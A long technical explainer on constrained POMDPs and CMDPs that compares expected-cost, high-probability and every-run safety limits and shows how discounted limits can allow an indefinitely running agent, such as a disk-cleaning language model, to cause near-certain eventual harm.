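# High-probability safety limits in constrained POMDPs, and what they imply for learned agents that run indefinitely

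## What is a constrained POMDP, and in what ways can it state a safety limit?

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that pursues a reward over many steps, cannot see the full state of its surroundings, and has to keep some measure of harm within a limit. Engineers and computer scientists use it, and a simpler version in which the state is visible, for problems such as driving a rover with a limited tolerance for wheel damage, choosing drug doses and running power grids. The limit can apply to the average over all possible courses of events, to all but a small fraction of them, or to every one. It can also apply to the total harm, its long-run rate or the harm at single moments. These choices need more care when the agent runs indefinitely, because a small risk that recurs at every step adds up.

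### The model

Suppose a language model can run commands on a company's servers and has the job of freeing disk space. The *state* is everything about the servers that affects what happens next, including whether some folder holds the only copy of its data. An *action* is a command, or a question to a human colleague. After each action the agent receives an *observation*, the text that comes back. The agent never sees the state itself, only its context, which contains its instructions and its *history*, the record of past commands and outputs. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible history. A *run* is one complete sequence of states, actions and observations.

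Each step also yields a *reward* (disk space freed) and a *cost* (data lost for good). The *horizon* is the number of steps that count. If it is infinite, the total reward and cost can diverge, so the usual model multiplies the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 100 counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a cost at step 500 for about 0.7%.

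Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard definition. A POMDP consists of finite sets of states $S$, actions $A$ and observations $O$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$; a reward function $R(s,a)$; an observation function $Z(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$; a discount factor $\gamma$; and an initial *belief* $b_0$. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the next one:

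$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(s', a_t, o_t) \sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s')\, b_t(s).$$

Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that a folder is the only copy, then searches for a backup. If a backup exists, the search reports one 95% of the time. If none exists, the search still reports one 20% of the time because its index is out of date. The probability that the folder is the only copy falls to 2.3% after "backup found" and rises to 64% after "no backup found". We don't need to assume that a language model calculates these probabilities. The belief is a function of the history, so a policy that acts on the history can already use any information in the belief.

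A constrained POMDP adds a cost function $C(s,a) \ge 0$ and a threshold $d$. In the form that Ho and colleagues define, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Both averages are taken over the hidden initial state, the transitions, the observations and any random choices in the policy $\pi$. If the state is visible, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The same formulation allows several costs, each with its own threshold.

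An agent that can't see the full state may earn less reward under the same safety limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports an experiment in a grid world with noisy observations that can look the same from different cells. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns a policy from reward, by trial and error.) With the state hidden and a cost limit of about 0.692, the best constrained policy that the planner found earned a reward of 3.426. Dropping the limit raised the reward to 3.898 and the cost to 1.302, nearly double what the limit allowed. Keeping the limit but making the state visible raised the reward to 4.162, so in this example hiding the state reduced the reward more than imposing the limit did. The constrained policy was also more cautious when the state was hidden. From some unsafe cells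 it headed for the edge of the grid, whereas the policy that could see the state used the central corridor.

### How the limit treats chance

The disk-cleaning agent has at least three possible policies. It can delete the folder at once, which destroys data in 10% of runs. It can search for a backup, then delete the folder if the search reports one and ask a colleague otherwise. This destroys data in 2% of runs, because there is no backup in 10% of runs and the search falsely reports one in 20% of those. Or it can always ask a colleague, which destroys no data but wastes a lot of time.

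An *expected-cost limit* bounds the average cost over all possible runs. A *high-probability limit* requires that a run be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the *violation budget*. An *every-run limit* allows no violations, except perhaps on a set of runs with probability zero. If δ is 5%, the policy that searches first meets the high-probability limit. Only the policy that always asks meets the every-run limit, because no search result reduces the probability of an only copy to zero. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the same reason for using a probability limit in robot navigation, that no controller can guarantee the robot will stay out of the collision zone when the noise is unbounded.

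In this small example, the expected-cost limit and the high-probability limit agree because the cost is 0 or 1 and can occur at most once per run, so its average is the probability of a loss. The two limits differ when the size of the loss varies.

Suppose policy A has a cost of exactly 1 on every run, while policy B has a cost of 0 on 99% of runs and 100 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean cost of 1, so any limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both. A limit that requires the cost to stay at or below 10 with probability at least 99.5% allows only policy A, because policy B exceeds 10 on 1% of runs, twice the permitted 0.5%.

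The high-probability limit is sometimes the looser of the two. A policy that costs 9 on every run satisfies it, but its expected cost is nine times an expected-cost limit of 1. The high-probability limit also ignores how bad a violation is. If the requirement is relaxed from 99.5% to 99%, Policy B passes, and it would still pass if its bad runs cost a million instead of 100. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists another family of limits, based on risk measures, that does account for severity. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. Over the worst 1%, that average is 1 for Policy A and 100 for Policy B.

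A tight enough expected-cost limit guarantees that the high-probability limit holds. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds 10 is at most its mean divided by 10, so a mean of 0.05 or less satisfies the 99.5% requirement. But Policy A's mean is twenty times that threshold, so this limit would rule out Policy A even though its cost never comes near 10.

The high-probability form is the older of the two in the operations-research literature. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how an oil company should schedule heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) turned the idea into a general method for planning over time under uncertainty, and high-probability limits are still also called *chance constraints*. *Deterministic Equivalents for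 Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes the approach as one that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". The standard reference for the expected-cost form is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose theorems make that form unusually easy to compute with when the state is visible.

### How the limit treats time

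Independently of chance, someone has to decide how costs at different steps combine. Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, $G$ for the set of safe states, and

$$\bar c = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c_t$$

for the long-run average cost of a single run. (The limit superior is there because the running average may never settle.) Crossing the two choices gives twelve forms.

| | Expected-cost limit | High-probability limit | Every-run limit |
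|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$ | $\Pr(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d) \ge 1-\delta$ | $\Pr(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d) = 1$ |
| Long-run average | $\limsup_n \frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}[\sum_{t<n} c_t] \le d$ | $\Pr(\bar c \le d) \ge 1-\delta$ | $\Pr(\bar c \le d) = 1$ |
| Check at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le d_t$ for each $t$ | $\Pr(c_t \le d_t) \ge 1-\delta$ for each $t$ | $\Pr(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for each $t$ |
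| Never once | $\mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps outside } G] \le \delta$ | $\Pr(s_t \in G \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta$ | $\Pr(s_t \in G \text{ for all } t) = 1$ |

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study high-probability limits on the discounted sum, motivated by failures that an average can hide, such as rare overloads in an energy system. Discounting makes sense for money, because a later loss is a smaller one, but it is a poor fit for irreversible harm. At γ = 0.99, destroying a database at step 500 gets less than a hundredth of the weight of destroying it at step 5, even though the loss is just as complete.

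A long-run average gives all steps equal weight, so no finite number of violations affects it. An agent that wipes one server and then behaves perfectly forever has a long-run average cost of zero. Limiting the average makes sense for wear, delay or error rates, but even then it matters whether the limit applies to the expected average or to the average of each run. Suppose hidden conditions at the start decide, with even odds, whether an agent incurs a cost of 0 at every step or 2 at every step. The expected average is 1, but half of all runs average 2. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares a limit on the expected average with the requirement that the average stay below the limit with probability one. The two are equivalent for certain classes of decision process, but for many nontrivial problems they allow different policies and have different optimal ones.

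In the every-run column, the check at each step and "never once" are equivalent, because if each step is safe with probability one, so is the whole countable sequence of steps. In the high-probability column, they can differ greatly. If an agent runs 100 commands, each with a 1% probability of doing damage, it meets a 1% limit at every step. But the probability that the run contains some damage could be as low as 1%, if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, or as high as 100%, if each command fails in a different 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, it is 63%.

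Authors call both forms chance constraints, so the formula needs checking each time. The probabilistic constraint in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, applies to each time step separately. The limit in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* is joint. It bounds the total collision probability over T steps, so the planner can take most of its risk on a difficult stretch. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, also uses a joint limit, which requires the entire trajectory to stay inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), δ is instead the required probability of safety, so a δ close to 1 is strict there but lax in almost every other paper.

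For an agent that runs indefinitely, the natural safety limit for a catastrophe is to require that, with high probability, it never happens. Whether any policy can meet this limit depends on the environment, and often none can.

Hidden state changes what all twelve forms mean, because the costs and the safe set depend on the true state, which the agent may never learn. For example, the disk-cleaning agent can destroy the last copy of a file, receive the usual confirmation that the command succeeded, and continue with no record of the violation in its context.

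### Two meanings of "soft"

Many authors call the every-run limit a *hard* constraint, but "soft" has no such settled use. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) uses "probabilistic (soft) constraints" for limits that hold with sufficiently large probability. High-probability limits are soft in this sense, because they allow violations but bound how often they occur.

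Elsewhere, a soft constraint means a penalty. Brunke and colleagues rank three levels of safety, from hard to probabilistic to soft, so they do not count a probabilistic limit as soft. Their soft level includes both penalties for violation and limits on expected cost. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the penalty version. A requirement $g(x_k,u_k) \le 0$ on the state and the control input becomes $g(x_k,u_k) \le \varepsilon_k$, where the slack $\varepsilon_k \ge 0$ measures the violation at step $k$, and the objective to be minimised gains a term $\lambda_1\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2$. This penalty does not bound the probability of violation. If breaking the rule always improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty worsens it, the best policy breaks the rule every time. In convex problems,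 however, a large enough $\lambda_1$ recovers the solution of the hard-constrained problem whenever one exists, so a penalty can be stricter than a probabilistic limit.

A water-reservoir problem in *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (2016) uses both kinds of limit, with a sensible rule for choosing between them. If a violation has a known price, the objective includes that price as a penalty. If a violation is tolerable occasionally but can't be priced, the problem limits its probability. Bounds that must never be violated stay hard. Many of the harms that an agent with access to a company's servers could cause seem to belong in the second group.

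### Which forms convert into which

The choice of form would be a matter of convenience if every form could be rewritten as every other. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) worked out how seven common forms relate for processes with an observable state and a fixed finite horizon. They remark that the key ideas extend to infinite horizons. One form *transforms* into another if every limit in the first has a counterpart in the second that admits exactly the same policies. A *conservative approximation* is a weaker relation in which the counterpart admits only policies that the original limit admits, but may exclude some of them.

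Wachi and colleagues use a remaining budget, which starts at $\eta_0 = d$ and becomes $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma$ after each step. Because costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. This turns a limit on a sum into a check at each step. It works directly for the every-run form, and for the expected-cost form after averaging both sides of the inequality. Wachi and colleagues conclude that the cumulative forms are special cases of the step-by-step forms with changing thresholds.

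The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the thresholds $\eta_t$ depend on what the agent has already done, and no list of numbers fixed in advance can replace them. With two steps, γ = 0.9 and a total limit of 1, the agent may incur a cost of 1 and then 0, or 0 and then 1. Fixed limits that allow both of these must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also allow 1 followed by 1, a discounted total of 1.9. In effect, the conversion moves the budget into the state. Lu and Yi do this for the high-probability limit on a discounted sum. They track the remaining budget and count a violation when it drops below zero. This turns the limit on a sum into a "never once" limit in a larger state space, so the two high-probability forms can share one analysis. Under partial observability, an agent that cannot observe its costs cannot observe its remaining budget either, so it must also hold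 beliefs about the budget.

Between probability and expectation the road runs one way. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t \notin G) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(s_t \notin G) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps outside } G].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is below δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also below δ, so the high-probability limit holds. The converse is false. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state on 0.5% of runs and stays there for 200 steps has an expected count of 1. It satisfies a 1% limit on the probability of violation, but its expected count is 100 times the corresponding limit of 0.01.

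Applying the cost only on first entry into failure closes this gap, because the expected count then equals the probability. Kushwaha and colleagues recommend this and write that the expected cost becomes "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. The discounting deserves more attention than they give it, because Wachi and colleagues state their result for γ = 1, and with any smaller γ the inequality can reverse. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to destroy the database at step 500 has a discounted expected cost of 0.0066, which satisfies a limit of 1%.

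Wachi and colleagues' conversions connect the every-run forms to one another but not to the expected-cost forms. The two kinds of limit agree when the limit is zero, because a non-negative cost with a mean of zero is zero on every run, except for a set of runs with probability zero. When the limit is above zero, bounding the expected cost does not guarantee a bound on the cost of any particular run.

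The great majority of research has studied limits on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty methods for limiting an expected discounted sum and four for the joint chance constraint. They note that most work on the joint chance constraint relies on approximations or special assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. Two years later, Kushwaha and colleagues still assume expected cumulative cost unless their survey states otherwise, explaining that it covers many practical cases and has the best-developed theory.

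## What does a limit on expected cost guarantee?

A limit on expected cost leaves open how much the cost varies between runs, and a discounted limit also leaves open what happens late in a run. Altman's method makes these limits easy to compute with by replacing each policy with a table of expected counts. Both gaps arise because the table doesn't record which counts belong to the same run or in what order they occurred.

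### From a policy to a linear program

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first works out which tables of counts a policy can produce, then turns the choice of policy into a linear program, and finally derives a second, dual program from the first. The method requires a visible state. For the discounted criterion, the table is the *occupation measure*

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

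the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits scaled down. The expected discounted reward is then $\sum x_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$ and the expected discounted cost is $\sum x_\pi(s,a)C(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, although they depend on the policy itself in a complicated way.

Not every table of non-negative numbers comes from a policy. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the start of the run or from an earlier step. If $b_0$ is the distribution of the initial state, the program is

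$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)C(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=b_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

Dividing each entry of the solution by the total for its state gives a policy: $\pi(a\mid s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. Some papers, including *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities.

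The recovered policy is *stationary*, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The agent does no worse by ignoring its history, because any policy, even one that uses memory, produces a table that satisfies the equations, and the stationary policy recovered from that table has the same expected reward and cost. Altman extended this result to countably many states in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*.

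If the disk-cleaning agent's server always has more to delete, there is only one state. A quick command frees 10 gigabytes and slows the server for 1 minute. A gentle command frees 4 gigabytes and slows it for 0.2 minutes. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 52 discounted minutes, the balance equation becomes $x_q+x_g=1+0.99(x_q+x_g)$, so the counts add up to 100. The cost limit $x_q+0.2x_g\le 52$ then allows at most 40 quick commands. The best table has 40 quick and 60 gentle commands, which free 640 discounted gigabytes. The stationary policy that produces this table chooses the quick command with probability 40% at every step.

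### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without a limit, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in a finite model of this kind. With the limit, the only deterministic stationary policy the agent can use is to always send gentle commands, which frees 400 gigabytes. Always sending quick commands would have an expected cost of 100 minutes, which exceeds the limit. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between gentle and quick commands lets the agent use exactly what the limit allows.

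An optimal policy may need to randomise, but with $K$ cost limits it needs at most $K$ extra actions in total, beyond one per state. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many positive entries as constraints. Here there is one balance equation per state and one constraint per cost limit. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive entry, because the agent must act there, which leaves at most $K$ entries for extra actions. Feinberg and Shwartz prove this for countable state spaces and compact sets of actions in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996).

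The same kind of count applies to some other criteria. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses it for conditional value at risk and finds that the optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. For average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that the count depends only on the limits that bind at the optimum. If those limits span $r$ dimensions, a mixture of at most $r+1$ deterministic policies is optimal.

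The dual program gives another view of the coin toss. It replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda C(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda d\Big\}.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the inner problem is an ordinary decision process without a limit, which dynamic programming can solve. On the server, a quick command is worth $10-\lambda$ and a gentle one $4-0.2\lambda$. Both are worth 2.5 at $\lambda=7.5$. A hundred discounted steps at 2.5, plus 7.5 × 52, comes to 640, the same value as before. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that the two programs have equal values under suitable conditions for total costs, including discounted costs as a special case.

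The penalty of 7.5 gigabytes per minute of slowdown is also how much more the agent could free if the limit allowed one more minute. But the penalty doesn't determine the policy. At 7.5, quick commands, gentle commands and every mixture of the two score equally well, including the policy that exceeds the limit by 48 minutes. At any lower penalty quick commands score best, and at any higher penalty gentle ones do, so no penalty makes the 40% coin toss the only best choice.

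### Many policies share one table

Very different behaviour can produce the same table of expected counts. Each of the following policies sends exactly or very nearly 40 discounted quick commands in expectation and meets the limit of 52 minutes.

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Discounted cost of a single run | Long-run cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40% chance of a quick command at every step | 52 | nearly always 44 to 60 | 0.52 |
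| One coin toss at the start: always quick in 40% of runs, always gentle in 60% | 52 | 100 or 20 | 1 or 0.2 |
| Quick for 50 steps, one coin toss, then gentle for good | 52 | 51.6 or 52.1 | 0.2 |
| Gentle for 92 steps, then quick for good | 51.7 | 51.7 | 1 |

The policy with one coin toss at the start is optimal, but it exceeds the limit by 48 minutes in 40% of runs. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when one can split a randomised stationary policy in this way, so that its occupation measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove that under mild conditions a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies solves a problem with $J$ limits. Within the theory, someone who sets an expected-cost limit therefore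 has no reason to prefer the randomised stationary policy to one whose cost is nearly twice the limit in 40% of runs.

The policy that starts with quick commands comes from a second theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz. They show that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward, and that before then it randomises over at most as many extra actions as there are limits. This is useful for a safety limit because an auditor knows exactly what the agent will do from step 51 on, whereas a randomised stationary policy may keep randomising forever.

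The last policy in the table is the most worrying for an agent that runs indefinitely. It slows the server for a full minute at every step from the 93rd onward, and a discounted limit permits this because those steps have a combined weight of less than 40 out of 100.

### Averages over runs and averages within a run

Altman's book also treats the undiscounted *total* cost, which is finite only if the costs eventually die out, and the long-run *average*. For averages, the entries of the table are long-run fractions of time. They add up to 1, and the balance equations lose both the starting term and the discount factor:

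$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a).$$

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states that this simpler program yields an optimal policy provided that the process is *unichain*. A unichain process ends up, under any fixed policy, in a single *recurrent class*, a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. Almost every run of a given stationary policy then has the same long-run average. If the expected average is within the limit, so is the average of almost every run, and the agent gives up no reward by meeting the stricter requirement.

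The guarantee changes when the process can settle into different classes. Suppose the agent starts on an old server, where each step of work frees 1 gigabyte and delays the server's users by 1 minute. The agent may move at any time to a new server that has nothing to clean and no users to disturb, but it can't move back. The limit is an average delay of 0.5 minutes per step.

One policy tosses a fair coin at the start, then either stays on the old server or moves permanently. Its expected average cost is 0.5, so it meets the limit, and it frees 0.5 gigabytes per step in expectation. But half of its runs cost 1 minute per step forever, which is twice the limit.

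No stationary policy comes close to this reward. If the agent leaves the old server with any fixed positive probability at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its long-run reward is zero. If it never leaves, it breaks the limit. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) states more generally that stationary policies are enough for constrained discounted problems but not for constrained average-reward ones.

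The stricter limit, on the average of almost every run, is better behaved. Ross and Varadarajan first studied it in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). For *communicating* processes, where the agent can get from any state to any other, they proved that if any policy meets the limit, some stationary policy meets it and earns almost the best possible reward. They also gave an algorithm for finding such a policy using a parameterized linear program. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extends the existence result to all finite processes. The proof divides the states into maximal recurrent classes and a remainder of transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. In the two-server example, the agent must move to the new server to meet the strict limit, and the stationary policy "always move" is optimal.

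Sometimes a stationary policy can only be almost optimal. If the agent could move back and forth between the servers but wasted a step each time, it would do best to spend half its time on each and switch as rarely as possible. A stationary policy can make switches very rare, but making them rarer still would always improve it slightly, so no stationary policy is the best.

A limit on each run implies the corresponding limit on the expected average. For bounded costs, this follows from Fatou's lemma, an inequality between the expectation of a limit and the limit of expectations. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) uses the lemma for rewards. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) describes a partial converse for some multi-class processes, where a limit on every run is equivalent to a separate expected-cost limit within each class.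 Haviv found in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that under a single expected-cost limit across all the classes, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality.

### Percentile criteria

The strict limit can be impossible to meet when chance decides which class the process enters. Suppose the agent has to leave the old server and has two migration tools. In 90% of runs, tool A moves the users to a server with an average slowdown of 0.1 minutes per step, and in the other 10% to one with an average of 3. Tool B always moves them to a server with an average of 0.45. If only tool A were available, no policy could keep the average slowdown below 0.5 in every run.

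Filar, Krass and Ross (1995), in *Percentile Performance Criteria for Limiting Average Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether a policy exists whose long-run average reward reaches a given target with at least a given probability. With costs in place of rewards, this is the high-probability limit $\Pr(\bar c\le d)\ge 1-\delta$. Both migration tools meet an expected-cost limit of 0.5, since their mean costs are 0.39 and 0.45, but only tool B meets a requirement that 95% of runs stay below 0.5.

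Almost every run eventually settles in one part of the state space, and within that part the agent can work towards the lowest average cost available there. The problem is then to maximise the probability of settling in a part where that cost meets the target. The highest achievable probability therefore changes in jumps as the target rises. It is zero for a target below 0.1, 90% from 0.1 up to 0.45, with tool A, and 100% from 0.45 upward, with tool B. Filar and colleagues show that the achievable pairs of target and probability always have this discrete structure, and they give an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy for any achievable pair. Adding further rewards or constraints makes the problem harder. They solved most of those cases with linear programs and left several open.

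Limiting a percentile of the long-run average makes sense for slowdowns, but not for a catastrophe that happens once, because a single event does not affect a long-run average. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning uses a discounted sum, which a single event does affect.

### What a discounted limit means for a single catastrophe

The expected discounted cost is exactly the expected undiscounted cost of a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, independently of everything else. Such a process is still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so its expected total cost before stopping is $\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[c_t]$. Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* builds on this equivalence between discounted decision processes and processes with a finite, random lifetime. At γ = 0.99, the average lifetime is 100 steps, and about 1% of runs are still going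 at step 458.

Let $\tau$ be the step of the first violation, with $\tau=\infty$ if there is none, and let the cost be 1 at step $\tau$ and 0 at every other step. The discounted cost is

$$D=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\Pr(\tau\le h),$$

where $\gamma^\infty=0$. It equals the probability that a violation occurs before the random stop. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the violation probabilities for all horizons, with most of the weight on short ones. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a limit on such an average, call it a chance constraint and convert it into a constrained decision process with a discounted cost. *MESA* (2021), a method for adapting safely to changed conditions, likewise limits a "discounted probability of future constraint violation". Both are legitimate definitions.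 They describe the risk of an agent that will probably stop soon, and the trouble begins when someone deploys the agent without the stop.

How much does $D\le d$ guarantee about an agent that keeps going? A violation at or before step $T$ contributes at least $\gamma^T$ to the expectation, so $D\ge\gamma^T\Pr(\tau\le T)$, and therefore

$$\Pr(\tau\le T)\le d\,\gamma^{-T}.$$

The bound grows exponentially with $T$. It reaches 1, and so becomes uninformative, at $T=\ln(1/d)/\ln(1/\gamma)$, which is about 458 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$. The discounted cost alone cannot give a tighter bound, because an agent that is safe except at step $T$, where it causes a violation with probability $d\gamma^{-T}$, has a discounted cost of exactly $d$.

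It doesn't take such a contrived agent to exploit the gap. Suppose the *hazard*, the probability of a first violation at a given step when there has been none before, is a constant $h$ = 0.0001. Then

$$D=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t h(1-h)^t=\frac{h}{1-\gamma(1-h)}\approx 0.0099,$$

and the agent passes the limit of 0.01. The probability that it has caused a violation nevertheless tends to 1.

| By step | Most that the discounted limit allows | Constant hazard of 0.0001 |
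|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 56% | 3.9% |
| 458 | 99.8% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

An agent with a constant hazard satisfies the limit if that hazard is at most $d(1-\gamma)/(1-d\gamma)$, here about 0.000101. For such an agent, a discounted "1%" therefore limits the rate of violation to roughly one per 10,000 steps. If the agent takes one step a minute and somebody restores the system after each violation, it can destroy a database about once a week on average and still satisfy the limit.

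Raising γ postpones the problem. At γ = 0.9999, the bound lasts for about 46,000 steps. Tightening $d$ also works up to a chosen horizon, but $d$ has to be very small. Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 1% by step 1,000 at γ = 0.99 requires a $d$ of about 0.0000004. A third option is to set the cost of a violation at step $t$ to $\gamma^{-t}$ instead of 1, which cancels the discount. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a suitable choice of cost makes the discounted limit imply a joint probability limit over a finite horizon, although the two are not equivalent. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) states a similar result. For any risk level, there is a discount factor close enough to 1 and a horizon short enough that the discounted limit is a conservative substitute for the joint one.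 The paper calls part of its argument heuristic. Even if the result holds in full, it suits a course of treatment, which ends, much better than an agent with no end date.

People often discount safety costs for computational reasons, not because they believe later harm matters less. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a discount factor to guarantee that repeated updates of its equation for reaching a goal while avoiding failure converge to one solution. The undiscounted equation lacks this guarantee. Discounting also doesn't change whether an outcome is possible. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy has a positive discounted value for arriving safely at a target set exactly where its undiscounted probability of doing so is positive. By the same logic, a discounted violation probability of zero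 means the true violation probability is also zero. At any positive value of $d$, the two can differ as much as in the bottom row of the table above.

### When "never once" becomes an expected cost

A limit on expected cost can express a lifetime probability exactly if the cost is undiscounted. Suppose we add a state called "violated", which the process enters the first time it would enter an unsafe state. It then stays there for ever without reward. Entering "violated" has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. Because this cost can occur at most once per run, its expected total is the probability of a violation. The requirement that a run be safe for ever with probability at least 1 − δ therefore becomes a limit of δ on the expected total cost, which Altman's linear program for total costs can in principle handle.

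A limit on the lifetime probability of a loss can still make the best policy a random one. Suppose the agent has a single job to do. A fast method is worth 10 and destroys data in 3% of runs, and a slow method is worth 4 and destroys none. If the limit is δ = 1%, the best policy uses the fast method with probability one third, for an expected value of 6. The lifetime probability of a loss is then exactly 1%, but this is an average over runs in which the agent accepts a 3% risk and runs in which it accepts none.

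Total costs are harder to handle than discounted ones, for two reasons given by Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*. Without a discount factor, the expected number of visits to a state may be infinite, as it is for any state that the agent keeps revisiting forever. The balance equations may also have solutions that no policy can produce. For example, inflow equals outflow in a closed loop of states however many visits it receives, so the program can assign any number of visits to a loop that the agent never enters. The usual remedy is to assume that the process is eventually absorbed under every policy, which rules out an agent that runs indefinitely.

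Later results relax this assumption but add their own conditions. Piunovskiy and Zhang allow policies with infinite counts but assume that no such policy is optimal. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* makes no assumption about how the states connect, but it requires a positive cost at every step, and a violation cost is zero at almost every step. Dufour and Piunovskiy's own theorem is the least restrictive. If their linear program has an optimal solution, then under some technical hypotheses a randomised stationary policy is optimal, even if the process is never absorbed. However, every objective must be an undiscounted total, and an agent that earns something at every step has infinite total reward.

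Using a long-run average avoids the infinite counts. Put a cost of 1 on every step spent in the "violated" state. A run's average is then 1 if it ever violates, however late, because it stays in that state for ever, and 0 otherwise. The expected average is again the probability of ever violating. A single catastrophe would normally have no effect on a long-run average, but it always does if the model treats the catastrophe as permanent. *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018) uses a long-run average in a similar way to maximise the probability of reaching one set of states while bounding the probability of reaching another, and solves the problem in finite models by linear programming.

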